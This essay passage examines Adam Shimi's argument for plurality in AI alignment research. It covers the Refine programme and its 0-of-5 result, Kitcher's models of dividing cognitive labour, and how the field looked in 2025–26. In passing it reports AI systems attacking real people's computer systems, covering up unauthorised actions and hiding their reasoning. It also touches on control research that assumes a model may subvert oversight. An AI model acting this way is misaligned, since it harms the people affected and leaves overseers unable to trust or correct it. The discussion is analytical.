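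The idea that evidence can be scattered explains reasonably well why one field might need plurality and another might not. It is less useful for deciding this in advance, because people mostly find out where the evidence lies by doing the research. Newtonian mechanics looks like a rich source of evidence now because so much came out of it. Shimi recognised that much work remained to make his conditions usable. In August he nevertheless wrote that the evidence in alignment is dispersed, so no single trick will be enough. The case for variety depends heavily on this claim, which he supported mainly with his general reasons for thinking the problem hard.

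He made the claim while explaining what he called "shapes of mind", the operationalizations that a person habitually prefers, which are influenced by education, knowledge and earlier life. Among the best-known conceptual researchers, John Wentworth seemed to him to approach alignment like a statistical physicist, and Paul Christiano like a theoretical computer scientist. If researchers' approaches depend on their shapes of mind, a field that wants different approaches should recruit different kinds of people. Shimi designed Refine to find people who think differently from existing alignment researchers.

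### What Shimi took from Chang

Shimi recommended chapters 2 and 3 of *Is Water H2O?*, on electrolysis and atomic chemistry, to readers who wanted the history behind his second premise. The passages he quotes when discussing the four levels also come from these chapters. His 2022 writings on pluralism and Refine do not draw on chapter 5, where Chang argues for pluralism itself. They do not draw on the phlogiston chapter either, so most of the historians' objections to Chang do not affect Shimi's argument.

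Shimi adopted some of Chang's interpretation along with the history. He quotes Chang's view that electrochemistry gained both from the different strengths of its systems and from the interactions between them. He also quotes a remark that even someone who wants a single superior system in the end may need a plural phase to get there. Temporary pluralism is enough for Shimi, so that remark suits his purposes better than Chang's full doctrine would. He wants a solution to one problem, expects that people may combine the partial views at the end, and sets aside the question of whether there is only one correct answer.

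Shimi's pluralism is also conditional, unlike Chang's. In another essay for Conjecture, from August 2022, Shimi complained that Karl Popper, Kuhn and even Feyerabend looked for simple rules for every science. He gave the example of physicists who assume that the unknown function behind their data is simple. This usually works in physics, but there is little reason to expect it to work for social processes. By the same reasoning, a field might have good grounds to concentrate on one approach, and Shimi's own counterexamples suggest that some do.

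Shimi wanted to produce new rival approaches deliberately, which went further than his historical evidence. Nineteenth-century chemists already had several systems, so their history mostly bears on whether a field should keep the rivals it has. The two chapters he used contain no case of anyone setting out to create a rival system for the sake of variety. Chang's doctrine does call for deliberately creating new systems, but in the part of the book that Shimi left out.

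### How Refine worked

Shimi modelled Refine on Y Combinator, a start-up incubator. He wanted participants to leave with their own research questions, whereas most other programmes placed people on established lines of research. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future, paid for the first cohort. Conjecture hosted it from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London. Participants received travel, housing and a stipend advertised at about $3,000 a month.

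The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Shimi had selected them first for persistence and resourcefulness, then for access to unusual ideas, and then for an understanding of alignment.

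The participants spent one week on the history and philosophy of science and another on how to gain knowledge about alignment. In the remaining ten weeks, each participant proposed an idea and discussed its assumptions, strengths and limits with Shimi. If they saw a way to improve the idea, the participant kept working on it. Otherwise, the participant wrote it up and started on something else. At the end, five established researchers (Byrnes, Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger and Ramana Kumar) were to read the work of at least a few participants and judge whether it excited them.

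Shimi called himself a "generalist mentor", someone who understands the problem and can see merits and faults in almost any approach. He hoped to give participants feedback without tying them to a mentor's view of alignment. But Refine had only one such mentor, and he taught his own abstraction of the problem in the second week. Refine's participants therefore all received the same set of assumptions, though possibly weaker ones than the ten sets that an apprenticeship programme with ten mentors would pass on. Before the programme started, they had also read essays by five established researchers, including Wentworth, Christiano and Hubinger.

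### None out of five

Shimi published his assessment on 24 November, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Refine had aimed to create researchers with "their own radically different agendas", and he scored it 0 out of 5. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly.

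The participants had published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. *Refine*, Ruby and Bagiński's index of posts connected with the programme, lists Bricman's proposal for tying an AI's internal representations to human ones, but also a newcomer's guide to the field and a post by Chin about having missed the crux of the alignment problem. The number of posts is therefore a poor measure of how many new approaches there were. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants had gained a deep understanding of the problem. He acknowledged that some feedback had been negative and that some participants already worked in the field. He did not report separate verdicts from the five evaluators.

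Shimi blamed the result partly on recruitment. Conjecture had advertised on effective altruism and rationalist websites and chat groups. Many alignment researchers already came from these communities, and Conjecture was unlikely to find linguists or sociologists there. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who wanted to start conceptual work immediately, could tolerate the difficulties of independent research, had their own ideas and learned from mistakes. Most participants did well on these traits, but each needed to improve in at least one. Fixing both problems in a three-month programme would have been hard, since a sociologist new to alignment would probably need longer to begin useful work.

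Shimi's third explanation is in tension with his original plan. In July he had considered a few key ideas more important than broad knowledge of the literature, and the programme had consisted mostly of discussing his own essays and giving feedback on ideas. He now thought it should have begun with explicit exercises, attempts to find flaws in existing models of alignment, and a broad survey of the state of the art. He may have been right to change his mind, because people who do not know the existing approaches cannot easily tell whether theirs is different. But newcomers who study more of the field first are also likely to absorb more of its assumptions.

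Conjecture (2022) reached a similar verdict the day before, in a review of its first eight months. It judged that Refine had worked better for building the field than as research, and reported that most participants most valued becoming more immersed in alignment and understanding its hard parts better. That is a real benefit, but different from producing people who see the problem in a new way.

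The result is weak evidence even about Refine's own method. If each participant independently had a one in ten chance of developing a radically new agenda, the chance of five failures would be 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. With a one in five chance, it would still be 33 per cent. Each participant's chance would have to be about 45 per cent for five failures to be a one-in-twenty event. A success rate of one in ten might well be worth paying for. At that rate, twenty-two participants would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one new agenda, for about $200,000 in stipends, plus housing, travel and staff. Results from five people over three months cannot distinguish such a programme from one that never works. A new agenda might also take years to become recognisable.

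Refine could not show whether variety helps alignment research, because by Shimi's own measure it did not produce the variety. Even if all five participants had founded new agendas, someone would still have had to find out whether those agendas led anywhere or gave other researchers something useful. The pilot does suggest that recruiting from the usual communities and giving people freedom and a sympathetic mentor is not a reliable way to get radically new approaches. All of Shimi's explanations for the result concern social and psychological factors, which he had set aside when he worked out his four levels so that he could first find the ideal strategy.

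By November Shimi also doubted Refine's goal of creating new researchers and new directions. He had become suspicious of goals this indirect because they leave the next generation to answer the main question, which is what people must do to solve alignment. He thought this might be reasonable if there were plenty of time, since the benefits of a larger field would compound, but in April he had written of a deadline of five to fifteen years. He also thought other people were better at building the field, and that SERI MATS was doing it well and might adopt some of Refine's ideas. He planned no further cohorts and returned to his epistemology team at Conjecture, which studied how researchers produce knowledge and how to speed up alignment research.

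This was more a change of priorities than a rejection of the July argument. Shimi did not say that the field had enough approaches, and he still saw value in reaching people with very different backgrounds. His new work was also indirect. In September, Conjecture's *Methodological Therapy* (2022) had conceded that the epistemology team had not yet explained how better models of knowledge production would quickly improve alignment research.

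Conjecture narrowed its own research at the same time. It still believed that a larger portfolio of bets would give the best chance of solving alignment, but decided to concentrate on one unifying agenda because its funding was limited. Chang's tolerant pluralism allows this, but the field stays varied only if organisations that narrow their work choose different agendas, and Conjecture could not control what other organisations chose.

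## Whether the argument carries over to alignment

Chang wants pluralism to last, but Shimi's case requires only temporary pluralism, which can be defended without relying on the history of chemistry.

### Dividing the work

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a ruler who decides what every scientist works on. One morning in 1787 the evidence favours phlogiston over Lavoisier's chemistry by 51 to 49, and at noon an experiment reverses the figures. If all chemists work on the better-supported theory, they all switch when they hear the result. The ruler would rather keep some chemists on each theory, and Kitcher thinks this can be the better choice even when one theory is plainly weaker. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have proved that no available force could move a continent, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit,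 went on developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. They may have been unreasonable to believe it, but geology benefited from their continued work on it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of temporary pluralism "competitive". The practical question is how many people should work on each method. In Kitcher's simplest model, a method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a fixed maximum.

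These numbers are invented for illustration. If *n* researchers work on approach A, it succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−*n*/20)). If *n* researchers work on approach B, it succeeds with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−*n*/20)), independently of A. The table gives the chance that at least one approach succeeds.

| | Everyone on A | 70 per cent on A, 30 per cent on B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers | 60% | 68% |
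| 10 researchers | 24% | 21% |
| 100 researchers, with a shared assumption | 60% | 63% |

With 100 researchers, adding more people to A would barely improve its chance of success. Moving 30 of them to B lowers A's chance by about one and a half percentage points and gives B a 23 per cent chance, which matters whenever A fails. With ten researchers, each person still adds a lot to A's chance, so moving three to B lowers it by about six points and gives B only a 4 per cent chance. A small field can therefore do better by concentrating on A, even if everyone in it agrees that B might work.

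On these numbers, a field should start to divide once it has about 25 people. Kitcher's own version assumes that at most one method can succeed. His rule is to divide if ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ < *kN*, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two ceilings, *N* is the number of researchers and *k* measures how quickly a method responds to extra people. That would put the threshold at about 14 people. Nobody knows the real values for alignment, but five researchers probably shouldn't divide and a million certainly should.

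In the last row of the table, both approaches rely on the same assumption, which has a 75 per cent chance of being true. Each approach is as likely to succeed as before, but they now tend to fail together, so dividing the field raises the chance of success by less than half as much. If a fully staffed A could fail only because the assumption was false, dividing the field would slightly lower the chance of success.

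Approaches to alignment often share assumptions. *Inoculation prompting* (2025), an entry in the annual Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, describes a method in which developers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it does not learn to misbehave more generally. The entry lists about a dozen conditions for this to help. For example, the model must learn roughly human concepts, must find it hard to deceive people without practice, and must not develop an inner process with goals of its own. Other methods of training today's language models probably depend on several of the same conditions. Having ten such methods is still worthwhile, but because they could all fail for the same reason, they offer much less protection than ten independent methods would.

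Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of people. On the curve he uses, if an approach needs 40 people to reach its full potential, 20 people get half of it and four get less than 3 per cent. One person who switches to such an approach achieves almost nothing, so Kitcher suggests that whole laboratories should move together. Shimi, by contrast, had assumed that the first person on a new approach finds the most, and Refine asked each of five people to start a separate agenda. If conceptual research needs critical mass, Refine would have done better to put all five on one new idea.

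In this model, Kitcher's methods each deliver a whole answer, while Shimi expects a solution to come from combining partial ones. If success needed both A and B, putting everyone on A would guarantee failure, so even a small field would have to divide, and it would probably still fail. With the same formulas, ten people split evenly would have less than a 1 per cent chance of success, and 100 people would have about a 15 per cent chance.

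### Time

The theory of ions came more than eighty years after Volta's battery, whereas Shimi wrote in 2022 of a deadline of five to fifteen years. A deadline has much the same effect as a smaller field, because both reduce the total amount of work that can be done. If the 100 researchers in the illustration have only a tenth of the time, they can do only as much work as ten researchers with the full time, so they should concentrate on A.

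But a deadline also leaves less time to return to neglected ideas. Chemists could return to an idea a generation after neglecting it. Alignment researchers may not have time to try a second approach after the first fails, so if they are going to try both, they have to do it at once. How these two effects balance depends on the size of the field, since a deadline is a reason for a handful of people to concentrate on one approach but for many hundreds to work on several in parallel.

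Kitcher's second model, for choosing between theories, includes urgency directly. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the probabilities that the favourite and its rival are true. Putting everyone on the true theory is worth *u*₁, and putting everyone on the false one loses the same amount. Dividing the field and finding out which theory is true is worth a smaller amount, *u*₂. If *p* is the chance that a true theory overcomes its difficulties when enough people work on it, dividing is better when *p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁. If *p* is one half and the probabilities are 55% and 45%, scientists should divide as long as *u*₂ is more than a fifth of *u*₁. At 80% and 20%, they should never divide. An urgent need to act raises *u*₁ relative to *u*₂, which favours putting everyone on the leading theory.

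Alignment researchers don't agree on odds like these. A researcher who gives their own approach an 80 per cent chance will want everybody to join it. A funder who hears this from supporters of several approaches, and has no reason to trust one group over the others, should see the odds as much more even. The funder therefore has a better reason to divide the money than any of the researchers do.

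Kitcher's model also assumes that one of the theories is true, while Shimi doubted that any current approach would be enough. It covers how to divide researchers among known approaches, not how to find new ones. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, who criticised Kitcher's model, use one that suits Shimi's problem better. Weisberg's University of Pennsylvania page on the project, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes a landscape in which each point is a research approach with its own payoff, and scientists learn the terrain only by exploring it. This resembles Shimi's picture of scattered evidence, and a funder would find it just as hard to use in advance.

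### One problem or several

How much variety alignment research needs also depends on how alignment is defined. If it means working out what is good and building a machine that pursues that as hard as possible, a small error could be disastrous, and researchers would have reason to draw on many philosophical traditions. Some researchers define alignment more narrowly, as getting an AI to do a particular task the way people meant. Markets, governments and public pressure would then determine which tasks AI performs, as they do for other technologies, and alignment researchers could leave most ethical questions to others.

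Critics of the narrow definition reply that an AI needs social and moral knowledge to interpret even ordinary requests, especially if it looks after people or gives legal advice. That seems right, but such a system may not need a precise theory of the good. Children learn to follow common sense without one, and a rough grasp of the good is less dangerous in a system that isn't maximizing a single goal. So the narrow definition reduces the need for philosophical variety more than the need for technical variety, because people who agree about the task can still disagree about whether training, monitoring or mathematical proof is the best way to achieve it.

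A similar argument concerns the kind of AI that researchers should prepare for. AI is a much larger field than alignment, so alignment researchers could leave the search for alternatives to deep learning (the training of large neural networks) to others. They could concentrate on whatever method is dominant and switch if something replaces it. This division of labour is sensible as long as they can switch quickly, which would be easier if a few people already understood the alternative.

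### Feedback and false assurance

Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer when a method produces one. Nineteenth-century chemists could nearly do this, since even rivals could weigh the same compound. In 2022 Shimi thought alignment researchers had no comparable check, because the systems they worried about did not exist.

Alignment researchers have more evidence to work with now. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Researchers can investigate such incidents and test their explanations, which makes alignment more like chemistry than it was in 2022. They still can't test directly whether a method that works on these systems will work on much more capable ones. Lindsey also notes that recent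 models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning, one of the easier sources of evidence, is becoming less informative.

Conceptual researchers can sometimes build their own checks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical group, wants to estimate how often a model will behave catastrophically from facts about what it has learned. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan in which researchers would watch structure form during training, use it to improve their estimate of the chance of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower that estimate, all without first having to see a catastrophe. ARC wants its estimates to compete with ordinary sampling, which means running the model many times and counting the outcomes. This goal has given ARC concrete technical problems, and Winer reports that work on them has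 also clarified the larger philosophical picture. Researchers could presumably compare such an estimator with sampling on common behaviours before relying on it for rare ones. This kind of operationalization let rival chemists check each other's work.

Where checks are poor, an extra approach can also do harm by producing a false solution. Suppose, again for illustration, that people have a one in ten chance of mistaking a failed approach for a successful one. If all 100 researchers work on A, the risk of a false solution is about 4 per cent. If 70 work on A and 30 on B, the risk is nearly 12 per cent, because B usually fails. The extra risk almost cancels the gain from dividing the researchers. A phlogiston chemist who was wrong about metals endangered nobody, but a company might release a dangerous system because it trusted a false solution.

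Rival groups have a reason to look for faults in each other's solutions, as Feyerabend stressed. If they caught half of the false ones, the risk would fall to about 6 per cent and dividing the field would be worthwhile again. So plurality is much safer when the groups examine each other's work, and tolerating approaches that never interact carries a risk in alignment that it did not carry in chemistry. But some dissent may damage a field's knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia gives climate scepticism as an example.

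People already disagree about which approaches give false assurance. AI control researchers design ways to get useful work safely out of a model, on the assumption that it may be trying to subvert them. One reader of the annual survey objected that control probably makes disaster more likely, because it reduces the chance of early warnings. Kitcher separates pursuing a theory from believing it, and a field can similarly pursue such an approach without relying on it. A funder can pay for work on an approach while a company or regulator refuses to count its results as evidence that a system is safe. Starting research should require much weaker evidence than releasing a model.

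### Where the people were in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the field had many approaches. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third edition of the survey produced by Arb Research, sorts about 800 links into dozens of agendas. These include work on debate between AIs, on the social instincts of the human brain, and on systems that would model the world without acting in it. Several theoretical programmes from 2022 were still active. Research on brain-like AI, which Shimi had defended despite his doubts, had six outputs in 2025.

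Effort was much less evenly spread. The survey's lists add up to roughly 200 outputs in interpretability (research on the inner workings of models), 180 in evaluations and 65 in theory. The survey estimates that more than 500 full-time workers are on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models by training on their outputs. Most of the industry funds this work. The non-acting "Scientist AI" had two outputs. The survey's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that address goal-directed systems' tendency to resist being shut down or changed.

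These figures are rough. The survey took about two hours per entry, used only public information, and mostly caught work that was already clear enough to write up, so early-stage conceptual work looks rarer than it is. A reader from AE Studio, a company whose research the survey covers, also found that the section on neglected approaches listed three of the company's outputs under titles that were not those of real papers. Still, errors of this size would not change the general pattern that there are many agendas and most people work on a few of them.

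Whether that is too concentrated depends on how promising the small agendas are. Kitcher's model often favours assigning most researchers to the most promising approach, and a theoretical agenda may not need many people. Employing a dozen theorists costs little compared with paying hundreds of engineers, though theorists also need time from the few people who can judge their work. Experimental approaches cost more because they need computing power and often access to the internals of leading models. The field is also growing by about 20 per cent a year, according to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety. At that rate it would double in under four years, which would weaken the argument that it is too small to divide. The survey moves inactive agendas to a "Graveyard", and Chang might want someone to revisit them occasionally.

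Training programmes also affect how varied the field is. In Conjecture's announcement of Refine, Shimi wrote that PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines, came closer than SERI MATS to diversifying the field, although it did not aim to create new alignment researchers. After Refine ended, he said he had passed some of his ideas to the MATS organisers, who were trying to show participants more of the field than their mentor's view. He did not expect MATS to recruit people with very different backgrounds. He saw some chance that PIBBSS would, but it too had found it hard to attract social scientists.

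### Two teams narrow their aims

Two leading interpretability teams have recently changed direction. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that the team would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choose those it was best placed to solve, and measure its progress with experiments. A year later Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand fully how models work by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

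Lindsey's main reason is that developers now urgently need to know why models misbehave, and reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to find out. In Kitcher's terms, acting immediately has become more valuable. The team is still keeping some variety, since it is also starting research that describes models' thinking at different levels of abstraction.

The change is partly a success for temporary pluralism, because a small alternative already existed when the big programmes proved slow. The 2025 survey listed only three outputs under "pragmatic interpretability", compared with 33 for reverse engineering and 44 for sparse coding, a related method of breaking a model's activity into simple features. But both teams moved the same way, for similar reasons, at about the same time. If safety eventually requires a full understanding of how models work, fewer people will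 have been working towards that understanding. Each team may have made the right decision for itself while leaving the field less balanced than a planner would want, which is the kind of mismatch Kitcher warned about.

Kitcher thought ambition could correct this without a planner. People who want credit for a discovery will leave a crowded method for one where fewer people would share the credit, and in a large field they divide roughly in proportion to the methods' prospects. This works less well when large employers reward research they can use on this year's models. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that a good division also depends on institutions inside and outside science. In alignment, for example, universities and independent groups such as ARC could continue work that companies have dropped, if somebody funds it.

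### AI research agents

AI systems that carry out research could greatly reduce the number of people a minority approach needs. In the illustration, if agents let ten researchers do the work of 100, dividing the researchers 70 to 30 becomes an improvement instead of a mistake. One person with a neglected idea might also reach critical mass without persuading forty others to join. The 2025 survey already had a group of agendas under the heading "Make AI solve it", in which researchers use AI systems to supervise, explain or improve other AI systems.

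Using AI agents for the research risks making the approaches more alike. Shimi wanted to recruit people who think in different ways, but thousands of copies of one model presumably reason in much the same way, even when they work on different agendas, and could miss a flaw that all the agendas share. Using models from several companies would help somewhat, though companies train their models on much of the same text.

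Every agenda that relies on these agents would also assume that they are doing the research honestly. If they were not, approaches that looked independent could all fail for the same reason, as in the last row of the table. Lindsey reports AI systems trying to hide what they have done, so it seems worth keeping some approaches that people can develop and check without the agents.
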